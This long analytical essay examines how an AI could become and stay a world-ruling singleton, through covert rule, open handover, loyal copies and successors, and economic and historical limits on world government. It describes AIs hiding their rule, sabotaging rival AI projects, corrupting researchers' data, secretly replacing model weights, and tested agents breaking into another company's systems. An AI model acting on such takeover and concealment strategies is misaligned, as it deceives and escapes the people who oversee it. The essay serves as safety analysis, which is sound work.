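A covert AI might intervene only when someone tries to build another superintelligence. A parliament could then abolish the income tax, redraw the country's borders or start a war, and the AI would do nothing. But if the parliament paid for a rival AI, the covert AI would make the project fail, perhaps by burning out its chips or arranging better job offers for its best engineers.

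This AI has final authority on one subject. Like a machine that enforces a treaty against superintelligence, it is a singleton only if it could also control all other subjects. But in this case no government signed a treaty, so people might not know that their authority was limited.

People might detect the AI's hidden rule from the pattern of failures among the projects it sabotages. If half of all projects of that kind would normally fail, ten will fail in a row by chance only about one time in a thousand. If the AI instead persuaded governments to ban such projects, the ban would look like the governments' own idea.

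### Staying hidden or coming out

A hidden AI is not yet a singleton if people could still overthrow it after discovering it, because it needs secrecy to survive. A covert singleton could survive exposure, so it would hide only if hiding were useful.

The main advantage of hiding is that people don't organize against a ruler they don't know about. They also keep working, which matters to an AI without enough robots, and they would probably work better for ordinary wages than under an occupation. Existing governments would also keep order, so the AI wouldn't have to.

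But exposure becomes more likely the longer the AI rules. If the risk is 2% a year, the cumulative risk is 18% over ten years and 87% over a century. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. This does not show that any model secretly holds power or is trying to get it, and hiding from a monitor in a test is much easier than secretly governing a planet.

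Secrecy also limits what the AI can use. It could hide a modest amount of computing inside ordinary-looking companies, but people would notice if it covered the world's farmland with solar panels. AIs can secretly agree to divide up resources, as two do in *AI 2027*, but they can't use those resources on a large enough scale without being discovered.

A hidden AI can't deter people, because a threat works only if they know about it. An AI that ruled openly could announce that it would destroy any laboratory building a rival, and most people would never try. A hidden AI would have to find and stop every project, and each intervention would risk exposing it.

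Hiding is therefore most useful early on, when the AI still needs human workers and might lose a war. Once it has enough robots, it has much less to lose by revealing itself. An AI that wants vast resources would probably rule covertly only for a time, while one that only wants to prevent rivals might stay hidden indefinitely. Its rule could be hard to distinguish from a gradual loss of human influence with no ruler.

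### Handing over openly

In late 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued about whether humanity should deliberately give an AI this kind of authority. Scott Alexander discussed the idea in an October essay, *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh's *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026), Alexander distinguishes "successionism", the view that AIs should replace humans as rulers of Earth even at humans' expense, from "handoverism". Handoverists still put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best, a view Alexander finds plausible.

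He offers five designs, including one called "God". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes his proposal that people convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned could ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

Another design is called "Night Watchman". In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. An AI with a similar role could resemble Bostrom's undetectable enforcer, except that people would have chosen it and know it was there.

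An openly chosen ruler can have as much authority as a covert one. If a parliament set up a night watchman that could refuse a later order to stand down, the parliament would no longer have final authority. The advantage of an open handover is that people could argue about the terms beforehand and insist on a way to reverse the handover.

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would get to consent. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) also reports the objections that people who had given up oversight couldn't know whether the AI was still aligned, and that a permanent handover would take the choice away from later generations.

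I think the alignment objection is the more serious one for Alexander's "God", because that design depends on people judging the AI correctly before they give it power. If they judged wrongly, they would give a misaligned AI everything it might otherwise have had to take by force or deception.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes giving AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. These AIs would revise their values by thinking about moral questions. That could correct mistakes their makers had built in, but it would also make oversight harder. If the AIs' values moved away from the public's, people would have to decide whether the AIs had learned something or gone wrong.

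It is unclear how many people want a handover. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the leading AI companies holds some version of this view, and that it is more common among people in core roles at those companies. Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks when the essay appeared, so the estimate is a rough impression.

The argument became more heated on November 25, when Axios reported that executives at other companies were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic. According to its sources, the view was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism.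 I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, mentions a 2023 Anthropic slide that imagined a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the slide went through full company approval. The slide shows that someone at Anthropic had considered the idea, but not that the company plans to do it.

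Mowshowitz doesn't think handover is a good solution, but he considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AIs. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz replies that this would require limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

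*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people shouldn't dismantle their own institutions after a handover, because there is enough of a chance that AIs would give decisions back to humans. Japan's history offers some support for this advice. The imperial court had little power for centuries, but it survived, and in 1868 the shogun's opponents could build a new government around it. However, those opponents also had armies, while a parliament that had handed over its armed forces would have to hope that the AI returned them.

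## Keeping copies, subagents and successors loyal to one goal

An AI that ruled the world would probably run as millions of copies, build specialized AIs for particular jobs, and eventually replace itself with a better successor. If any of these came to pursue a different goal, the ruling AI would face the same alignment problem its developers had with it.

### When many copies are one agent

Suppose two copies of an AI each run a factory, and both want as many paperclips as possible to exist. If one copy learns that the other's factory wastes less steel, it sends its own steel there, because it doesn't care which of them makes the paperclips. It would also let itself be switched off if another copy could use its chips to produce more paperclips.

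If each copy wants "my own plan to succeed", that goal refers to a different plan in each copy, even if their code is identical. The first copy then keeps its steel and may try to take the other's.

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* treats several instances of an AI as one agent, roughly, if they share a lineage and work toward the same outcome, no matter who brings it about. A lineage includes copies, updated versions that keep the goal, and new AIs that older ones trained to have it. An altruist's clones would count as one agent, but a selfish person's clones would be separate agents because each would look out for itself. Two AIs from different companies would also be separate agents, even if their goals happened to match.

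A shared lineage probably matters most to a singleton as evidence that its copies have the same goal. Two unrelated AIs that both aimed to make paperclips would have little to fight about, but each would have to find out whether the other was telling the truth about its goal, whereas copies start with good reason to believe each other.

Even copies with the same goal can disagree about whether the next factory should be in Brazil or Canada, so they need some way to decide. They have fewer disagreements to resolve the more they share. Kaj Sotala, blogging as xuenay (2016), argued that the difference between many cooperating AIs and one AI with many parts may only be a matter of degree. Counting the copies as separate AIs makes little sense if each can use all the others' memories, and more sense if each has developed its own concepts and has to translate what the others tell it.

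In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib expects copies of an AI to be rivals by default. Training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself, because rewarding it whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would teach it almost nothing. The AI might therefore learn to want the paperclips it makes, rather than paperclips made by anyone. But an AI that trains alone never has to choose between making a paperclip and letting a copy make one, so both goals would earn it the same reward, and nobody can yet say which it would learn.

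Today's AI agents give only weak hints about whether a group of agents would stay loyal to one goal. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally worked together to break into another company's systems. One of them noted that helping a fellow agent wouldn't benefit its own task, but that the group might find a route they could all use. Colleagues with separate jobs might reason this way, and it doesn't suggest that the agent saw the other's task as its own. The agents also suspected that an impostor was among them, because anyone could post on their shared message board.

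When language models judge text, they also tend to favor their own, perhaps because they judge it by the same standards they used to write it rather than out of loyalty. This preference doesn't show that a model would make sacrifices for another copy. Both observations come from short tasks that people gave AIs. They suggest that instances don't automatically behave as one agent, but an AI that wanted to rule could deliberately give all its copies a common goal.

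### Trusting a smarter successor

An AI can predict a copy of itself fairly well, but not a much smarter successor. If it could work out everything the successor would do, it would have little need to build it. The old AI must therefore base its trust on general facts about the successor, such as its goals and how it reasons, rather than on checking each action in advance. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call this requirement the Vingean principle in *Understanding Trust*.

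Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper, which they announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent "tiles" if it would approve of building another agent very similar to itself, which would approve of building a third, and so on, like repeating floor tiles.

The simplest version concerns an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and accepts the same axioms. It might reason:

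1. The successor will act only if it can prove that its action makes paperclips.
2. Anything the successor can prove is true.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will make paperclips.

The second step is the problem because the successor uses the agent's own axioms, so the agent would have to prove that those axioms never lead to a false conclusion. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If a system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. An agent that could prove that conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

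An example shows why. Suppose the agent knows nothing about a red button, but can prove that if "the button makes paperclips" is provable, then it is true. Logicians can construct a sentence, S, which states: "If S is provable, then the button makes paperclips." The argument then goes:

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent can then also prove that S is provable, and putting the two together gives a proof that the button makes paperclips.
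2. The agent trusts its own proofs, so the button does make paperclips.
3. The agent has now shown that if S is provable, the button makes paperclips. But this is exactly what S states, so the agent has proved S.
4. Since S is provable, the button makes paperclips.

The agent never examined the button. If it trusted its proofs about everything, it could use the same argument to prove that the button destroys paperclips.

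An agent can prove that a set of axioms weaker than its own is reliable, so it could safely build a successor that reasons from those weaker axioms. That successor could trust only a still weaker one. If the first agent started with a hundred such levels below it, then after a hundred generations the last agent could not build a successor it trusted, even though each generation was supposed to be an improvement.

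### Ways around the obstacle

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests avoiding the problem by using the successor only as an assistant that proves theorems. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits. But the old AI would have to take every action, which would waste much of the successor's speed. The paper also offers a solution in which the agent relies on a weaker standard than proof.

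Another way is to change the rules of reasoning. Löb's argument depends on several assumptions, including the assumption in step 1 that an agent can prove it has proved something. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard assumptions about knowledge and belief lead to the same problem, and constructs two logics that avoid it.

An agent could also do without proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities, as Demski and colleagues note. They offer some first results for agents that choose whatever they expect to work best. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't want to modify the other agent when given the chance.

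An agent can't gain by rewriting itself if it decides in a single calculation what it would do in every possible situation, and if its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. The original agent could have planned to do anything the rewritten one would do. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because no real agent could plan for everything at once, and one that did would have no later decisions to trust.

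A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time and may therefore fail to cooperate with itself. In their example, an agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenters then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second round and have it choose again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. Pressing green both times is the better plan, but if the agent thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its other choice is red, it expects to earn more by pressing red.

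Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself if it never meets traps like this one. They admit this condition amounts to assuming the agent believes its own decisions are good. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

Trust also depends on which goals an agent uses to judge a change. An AI that wants paperclips could rewrite itself to want pebbles, which are much easier to find. This would be a disaster by its current goal, but an AI that only wanted to feel satisfied might do it immediately. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a 2016 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed that self-modification is harmless when an agent judges the future by its current goals.

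That result is about an idealized agent. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which alignment changed over a short series of updates, and treats what happens over a longer series as an open question.

The Löbian obstacle alone probably wouldn't stop a real AI from building a successor. People trust colleagues and hire people cleverer than themselves without proving that they can be trusted. A neural network could also act on its best guess, but that guess would often be wrong if the network didn't know how to choose its successor's goals.

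### Would a misaligned AI refuse to improve itself?

The usual account of AI takeover seems to require that alignment be hard for people but easy for AI. In this account, people fail to give an AI the goals they intended, and the AI then builds a series of smarter successors that all keep its goals. Salib argues that alignment would be about as hard for the AI as for people, so the AI would have good reason not to improve itself.

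In his main example, developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal into the right shape. The AI then trains a smarter successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips from molten metal is faster, and comes to value casting. The successor is better at earning the reward, but by the first AI's values it is a dangerous failure, because it will use up metal that could have been bent.

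The reward is easy to copy because it is a piece of code, but the goal that the AI actually learned is much harder to copy because it is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read. Salib gives a real example of a learned goal that differed from the reward. An AI learned to open chests in a virtual environment where keys were scarce. When it was put in a version with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys that were now useless.

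The AI would still face the danger if it retrained itself instead of building a separate successor. If the retrained AI valued casting, it wouldn't want to change back.

Salib considers three abilities that AIs could gain in any of six orders: improving AI, recognizing that a smarter AI could be dangerous, and aligning it. He thinks recognizing the danger is easiest, because ordinary filmgoers can do it, and that alignment is hardest. If so, AIs would want to stop improving at about the human level until they had solved alignment, and people would have a chance to solve it first. He adds that if AIs found alignment easier than improving AI, people probably would too, since people can already improve AI.

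*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* concludes that a misaligned fast takeoff requires that an AI can be both misaligned and able to solve alignment. In a reply to *AI 2027*, Gatlen suggests that Agent-4 might be reluctant to build Agent-5 without strong guarantees about Agent-5's goals, and might deliberately do poor work on it. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* describes a tabletop exercise in which the people playing misaligned AIs refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't think they could control the result. Because the players were human, the exercise mainly shows that people find the argument persuasive.

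No plateau has appeared so far, and AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies. This doesn't refute Salib, who predicted a plateau only if AIs could decide for themselves. Companies decide what today's models work on, and the models mostly comply.

### Why an AI might go ahead anyway

An AI might risk building a successor with the wrong goals because it expects to lose otherwise. Suppose it has a 50% chance of defeating its rivals as it is, and a 95% chance if it first builds a successor that shares its goals. Building the successor is the better choice as long as the chance of getting the successor's goals wrong is below about 47%. An AI whose company was about to replace it would accept an even higher chance of failure.

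Salib thinks AIs might escape this race more easily than people, because there might be only a few of them and they might show each other their code. They could also delay human researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their programs. But this works only if every AI that could build a superintelligence holds back. If ten AIs could each build one, and each had an independent 10% chance of being willing, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was willing.

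Companies also choose which AIs to keep. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* points out that AIs would be under pressure to believe whatever made them productive, for example, that their alignment methods probably work. A company could retrain an AI that refused to help, or replace it with one that had fewer doubts.

An AI could also become more powerful without changing the part that contains its goals. It could run on faster chips, make more copies, write better tools or train narrow assistants. The fictional AI Sable does some of this while it still can't safely redesign itself. In the passages that AI in Context quotes, Sable's developer is making a smaller version of it, and Sable secretly replaces that version's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) with ones it has chosen. Sable also builds a specialist in biomedicine that is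 too limited to do anything but follow orders.

Salib accepts that faster hardware carries less risk, but building a chip factory might attract attention. He also thinks speed alone could change an AI's priorities. To a mind running a thousand times faster than before, a truck that took an hour to arrive would seem to take six weeks.

An AI might also solve alignment before it built anything dangerous. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that human-level AIs could begin by building successors only slightly more capable than themselves, using the methods people had used on them. The essay presents this as a possible way to keep AI safe for people, but a misaligned AI could use the same process to preserve its own goals. Each step would need to be very reliable, since a 99% chance of preserving those goals at each of a hundred steps gives only a 37% chance of preserving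 them throughout.

As another commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* notes, the AI could study both its own program and the process that created it. Its developers never had this advantage with their own minds. The AI could run its own training again with small changes and observe the results. A simple goal such as making paperclips might also be easier to pass on than everything people care about. Even if the AI learned to align its successors with itself, that would do nothing to align them with humanity.

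Salib's argument therefore gives a better reason to expect AIs to delay than to stop for good. Delay could still matter a great deal, because an AI with a six-month lead might lose it by pausing for a year to study alignment. But if hundreds of millions of human-level copies could defeat humanity, as Karnofsky argues, the AI might not need a smarter successor until after it had won.

After a takeover, a singleton has a stronger reason to delay upgrades. With no rivals left, an upgrade that would produce 1% more paperclips is worth making only if the chance of losing everything is below about 1%. The singleton could spend a thousand years checking the design first.

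### Drift, corrupted copies and specialists

Even without upgrades, copies would change as they learned. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance per year of acquiring a different goal, a population of a billion would produce a thousand defectors a year. Most might be harmless, but one that wanted more copies of itself could spread. If its numbers doubled every month, there would be eight of them after three months and about a billion after two and a half years, so the singleton would have to find it early.

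Copies could also disagree about what their goal means. Suppose one copy learns to make molecule-sized paperclips. It can now make vastly more of them, but they can't hold paper, and another copy thinks they don't count as paperclips. Both copies are loyal to the original goal as they understand it, and the original AI may never have considered the question.

Other copies might become disloyal through damage or persuasion. A faulty chip could alter a copy's weights, or a human saboteur could do it on purpose. Someone might also send a copy false messages that seemed to come from the other copies, without changing its weights. In recent experiments, agents picked up cheating from one another, so bad habits might spread even without an attack.

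Specialized subagents pose a different danger because they may come to value their task for its own sake. A subagent trained to guard power stations, for example, might resist if the ruling AI later wanted to demolish one to build a factory. A guard with a narrow job and no ability to copy itself would be easier to overrule, but it might also fail to recognize an unusual attack. If a biology subagent knows far more biology than the AI that built it, the builder can't easily check its work, just as it couldn't check a smarter successor's.

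### Copying, inspection and resetting

An AI could make a hundred copies of its most loyal subordinate, while a human ruler has to rely on governors and generals who have ambitions of their own. The AI could also compare a short digital fingerprint of each copy's weights with the original's, which would almost certainly reveal a change to even one number.

The ruling AI could inspect its copies far more thoroughly than any government could vet its officials. It could put a copy in a simulation, offer it a chance to rebel, then restore it to its earlier state, with no memory of the test, and try again. If a disloyal copy took such a chance only 1% of the time, a thousand independent tests would fail to catch it in only about one case in 20,000. A clever copy might never rebel because it suspected that any opportunity was a test, but the ruling AI would be safe as long as the copy kept suspecting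 this.

The singleton could also restore every copy to its original state, say once a week, so that none could drift for longer than that. But the copies would lose whatever they had learned. They could leave notes for their replacements, though someone would have to check the notes for anything that might mislead the next copy.

None of this would work if the original AI were flawed. Exact copies have the same weaknesses, so an argument that turned one copy against the others might turn every copy that heard it. Making the copies different would reduce this risk, but the singleton could no longer check them by comparing fingerprints. It could keep an old version in storage as a standard, but that version might not understand discoveries made a million years later.

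These methods also work best when the copies are close together. A signal at the speed of light can reach the far side of Earth in less than a tenth of a second, but it takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. A copy there that asked for instructions would wait over eight years for a reply. If it thought a thousand times faster than a person, that would be like a person waiting more than eight thousand years.

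A copy light-years away could build a successor of its own, and the ruling AI would not learn of it until years later. Like Bostrom's space colonists, the copy would need a reliable desire to obey before it left. The singleton could avoid the risk by never leaving the solar system, but a singleton that wanted as many paperclips as possible would then give up nearly all the metal in the universe.

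## Whether one agent can govern the whole world

An AI might be unable to govern the whole world even if all its copies were perfectly loyal. Economists have argued since 1920 that no central authority can manage a whole economy well, and no empire has ever ruled everyone. But both the argument and the historical record concern governments made up of people. Some of the limits on those governments come from human weaknesses that an AI may not share. Others come from rivals, or from limits on the speed of computers and of light.

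### Planning without prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a state that owned everything could not plan rationally. Suppose engineers can build a railway through a mountain or around it. The tunnel needs more steel and labor now, while the detour needs more coal every year. A private company compares the two by adding up prices. But if the state owns all the steel, coal and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices and the planners can't tell which route wastes less.

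Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among people who could not easily pass it on. A shipping agent knows which freighter will leave half empty this week, but the ship would sail before a ministry found out. Prices spread the useful part of such knowledge. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why.

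Governing the whole world is hard partly because of human weaknesses. Officials can pay attention to only a few things at once, and the people who report to them have reasons to lie. Soviet factory managers routinely hid how much they could produce, because a good year led to a higher target for the next one. An AI could put a copy of itself in every port and factory, and a copy that shared its goal would have no such reason to lie. The copy could also make local decisions, such as how to fill a half-empty freighter, without reporting everything to a headquarters.

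The copies could also bid against each other for steel, which would produce prices without private owners. The economist Oskar Lange suggested something similar for human planners in the 1930s. His planning board would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up. Hayek doubted that the board could adjust prices quickly enough or that state managers would look for the cheapest methods as hard as owners do. An AI would have less trouble with either problem if it could change a billion prices a second and its copies all pursued the same goal.

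Limits on computation are harder to escape. The statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in 2012 that, with standard methods, the work of calculating an optimal plan grows roughly as the number of goods to the power 3.5, so twice as many goods take about eleven times as much work. If a computer could plan an economy of 12 million goods in a minute, it would need about 60,000 years to plan one with a thousand times as many. Numbers that large are easy to reach, because a planner has to treat steel in Brazil this week and steel in Canada next month as different goods. A computer a million times faster would still need three weeks, and by then the plan would be out of date.

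Even a superintelligence would probably have to plan approximately or divide the work among copies that traded with each other. Either approach would waste some resources, but human economies waste a great deal too, and people still govern countries.

The remaining part of Hayek's problem is that only people know what they want, and they often don't know until they see what is for sale. This matters to a ruler that is trying to please them. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has to know a lot about steel, but it doesn't need to know which shoes people like unless it still depends on those people.

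### How large can one organization grow?

Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) explains why companies exist even if markets are good at using knowledge. Inside a company, managers give orders and nobody bids, which avoids some of the costs of using a market, such as finding suppliers, bargaining and writing contracts. A company grows until doing one more task itself costs as much as paying an outsider to do it. Coase expected companies to reach that point because managers make worse decisions as they have more to manage.

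Suppose a company spends $10 on bargaining and contracts for every part it buys. Supervising its own staff to make a part instead costs $2 at first, and $1 more for each thousand employees it adds. The company should stop growing at 8,000 employees. If better methods halve all its supervision costs, it should stop at 18,000. If those costs didn't rise with size, it would have no reason to stop.

Coase thought that the telephone and the telegraph would make firms larger by reducing the cost of organizing people who were far apart. An AI might reduce that cost much further, because its copies could send each other the contents of their memories, while a manager can tell her staff only a few words a second. Human managers also spend much of their time dealing with employees whose goals differ from the company's. Coase's limit therefore comes mostly from the difficulty of managing humans, although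 distance would still slow an AI's communication somewhat.

In 1962 the economist Murray Rothbard combined Coase's argument with Mises's. He argued that a company that owned everything would have no outside prices, so it could not calculate whether it was making a profit or a loss. Walmart, which employs about two million people, plans a great deal internally but can still compare its costs with outside prices. Bidding among copies would give an AI some prices, but no independent party could show that they were wrong.

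A company that wastes too much goes bankrupt because its customers go elsewhere. Bostrom notes that a badly run country may likewise be overtaken by its neighbors, lose its people to them or learn from their example, and that a bad singleton would have no neighbors. He treats this as a danger for the people living under it, but it also helps the singleton survive. Rothbard's argument gives a reason to expect one owner of everything to be wasteful, but without rivals, its waste is much less likely to bring it down. The Soviet Union might have lasted a good deal longer if it had not had to keep up with the American military, and if its citizens had never seen how West Germans lived.

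### The best number of states

Governments face a similar trade-off over size. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) weighs the savings from sharing one government against the difficulty of governing people who want different things. A larger country can spread the cost of its courts, parliament and army over more taxpayers, but more of them will dislike what the government does.

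Their model puts the world's population evenly along a line. According to a review of their later book, *The Size of Nations*, a person's place on the line represents both where they live and what they want from government. Each country is a segment with its capital in the middle, and people are less satisfied the farther they are from the capital.

In a simple version, the line is one unit long and has *N* equal countries, each 1/*N* long. Nobody lives farther from a capital than half that length, or 1/(2*N*), and the average distance is half of this maximum, or 1/(4*N*). If each government costs *k* to run, and *a* is the cost of ruling people one full unit away, the total is:

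total cost = *kN* + *a*/(4*N*)

Adding a country costs another *k* but brings everyone a little closer to a capital. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at:

best *N* = ½ × √(*a*/*k*)

With *k* = 1 and *a* = 40,000, the best number of countries is 100. Governments then cost 100 in total, and dissatisfaction adds another 100. Merging all the countries into one would save 99 on government but raise the cost of dissatisfaction to 10,000. With *a* = 4, a single world state is best, at a total cost of 2. Dividing it into two countries would raise the total to 2.5.

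Because of the square root, uniting the world would take very large changes. To halve the number of countries, *a* must fall to a quarter of its value. If today's 193 countries were the best number, *a* would be about 149,000 times *k*. A single state costs less than two only when *a* is below eight times *k*, so *a* would have to fall about 19,000-fold if *k* stayed the same.

The world may not have the best number of countries. Alesina and Spolaore conclude that democracy leads to secessions, and that voters will create too many countries unless the winners from a large state compensate the losers. In the example with 100 countries, everyone pays 100 in tax. People next to a capital bear no dissatisfaction, but people at a border bear 200, so those at the border have the most to gain from forming their own country. Economic integration also increases the number of countries, because a small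 country loses less from its size when it can trade with everyone.

### What an AI would change

An AI could make governments much cheaper by running courts and tax offices as software. In the model this leads to more countries, because a region that disliked its government could easily afford another. If *k* fell to a hundredth and *a* stayed at 40,000, the best number of countries would rise from 100 to 1,000. If *k* and *a* both fell a hundredfold, the number would not change.

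To favor a single state, AI would have to reduce *a* much more than *k*. It could do this to some extent by governing different places differently. Human governments usually pass one set of laws for millions of people, partly because writing and enforcing thousands of sets would be too much work. An AI could give every town its own laws, schools and taxes, so that even people far from the capital would have policies close to what they want. It could also reduce *a* by persuading people to want the same things, though this would be less desirable.

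A misaligned AI might not need to do either, because *a* measures a burden on the people it rules. An AI that doesn't care about them would count their dissatisfaction only if it led them to strike, riot or sabotage its power stations. If they couldn't resist effectively, or if they were dead, *a* would be close to zero for the AI, and one government would be the cheapest arrangement whatever *k* was.

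The model leaves out the risk that an independent state might build a rival, which would give the AI another reason to avoid such states. If the AI expects each state to add *r* in danger, the first term becomes (*k* + *r*)*N*. With *k* = 1 and *a* = 40,000, the AI would prefer a single state once *r* reached about 5,000, even if it bore all the losses from its subjects' dissatisfaction itself.

A related paper, *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1996), suggests that a ruler who had already won could have trouble keeping the world united. It argues that countries tend to break up when war becomes less likely, because protection is one of the main benefits of belonging to a large one. In the simple version, if half of *k* pays for defense and the danger of war disappears, *k* falls from 1 to 0.5 and the best number of countries rises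 from 100 to 141. A world ruler with no foreign enemies would lose one of the best arguments for obeying it. It could still hold its territory together by force, as long as it was strong enough and its subjects were too weak to leave.

The size-of-nations argument therefore depends on human limits, more those of the subjects than those of the ruler. It is strong against a world state that needs its citizens' consent but weak against an AI that doesn't need it.

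### Why coalitions often fail

No empire has ruled the whole world. Many scholars explain this with balance-of-power theory, which holds that when one state threatens to dominate, the others form alliances or build up their armies until they can stop it. The usual evidence comes from Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They carried out eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, and their results contradict any theory that expects a general tendency toward balance. A book from the same project, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), reports that the outcome was domination by one power "over and over again". Two of the eight studies concern Rome, so they cover seven regions:

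| Region and period | Leading power | Where its power ended |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BC | Assyria | Babylonia kept rebelling, and helped destroy it in 612 BC |
| Greece and Persia, 5th century BC | Persia | It twice failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| India, 600–232 BC | Maurya Empire | It never held the far south, and fell about fifty years later |
| China, 656–221 BC | Qin | It conquered all its rivals, then collapsed within 15 years |
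| Mediterranean, from about 200 BC | Rome | Parthia and most of the German tribes stayed independent |
| Mesoamerica, before 1519 | Aztecs | Several neighbors held out, and one helped Cortés |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | Korea and Vietnam paid tribute but governed themselves |

Coalitions can fail because each member would rather let the others fight. Suppose ten states would each lose 100 if a conqueror won. A state that joins the coalition loses 15 and lowers the conqueror's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Joining reduces the state's expected loss from conquest by only 10, so it stays out. If all ten reason this way, the conqueror wins and each state loses 100, although they could have stopped the conqueror by all joining and losing 15 each.

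Kaufman and colleagues add that states are often unsure who the real threat is. A state may help a distant power against a dangerous neighbor and discover too late that the distant power was the greater threat. A state may also struggle to copy a conqueror's reforms, because the people who would lose from them are often powerful at home.

*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares ancient China, where one state conquered all the others, with Europe between 1495 and 1815, where none did. Hui argues that the two systems were very similar for a long time, and that theorists are wrong to treat Europe as normal and China as the exception. Would-be conquerors can break up alliances, lie, bribe, and use extreme brutality so that defeated enemies never recover. They can also reform their own states, for example by raising a national army, taxing everyone directly and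 appointing officials on merit. These reforms make conquest cheaper, and each conquest funds the next. Rulers who instead hire mercenaries and sell government posts may get an army sooner, but they weaken their state.

A superintelligence would probably be very good at all of these. It could offer every government a different secret deal, and it would have no aristocrats to block its reforms.

States may not want to resist a leading power that doesn't seem to threaten their territory. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that alliances against the strongest state were common in Europe but much rarer against the leading sea power. Coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller as power at sea became more concentrated, and states allied with the leader more often than against it. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers mostly want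 access to markets, not their rivals' land. An AI that sold useful services to every country would look more like a trading partner than an invading army, so governments might compete for its favor when they should be uniting against it.

Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the balance of power and concluded that they give strong grounds for rejecting it as the natural condition of international politics. He thought a weaker theory might survive, in which states often try to balance but don't necessarily succeed. So the rest of the world can't be relied on to stop an aspiring world ruler, though the ruler couldn't assume it would do nothing.

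### No outsiders left

None of these empires was a singleton. Kaufman and colleagues count a region as dominated if one power has military and political control over most of it, which is a much lower standard than being able to prevent any threat. Rome counts as dominant under their definition, even though it could never subdue Parthia. So history is good evidence that balancing often fails, but it contains no example of an agent that no rival could threaten.

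Conquest often created new opponents. When an empire absorbed its neighbors, it acquired new neighbors beyond them, and tribes that had never had a government sometimes formed one to defend themselves. In modern Europe, states at the edge, especially Russia and later the United States, repeatedly joined in against whoever was about to dominate the center. But an empire that covered the planet would have no outside neighbors, so new opponents could come only from its own subjects or space colonists.

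Before about the 17th century, empires usually stopped growing because their rulers could no longer hold them together. By 1259 the Mongols ruled from Korea to eastern Europe, and no coalition had beaten them back. Then Möngke Khan died, two of his brothers fought over the succession, and the empire split into four. Communication was also slow, and a king of Spain who wrote to his governor in Manila could wait two years or more for an answer. Kaufman and colleagues think empires grew larger and more stable when rulers found better ways to administer them and faster ways to communicate.

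By the 18th century, the strongest European states could govern large territories with fewer revolts and civil wars, and rival coalitions became the more important obstacle. It took Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and several smaller states to defeat Napoleon, whereas Alexander's empire was divided among his own generals.

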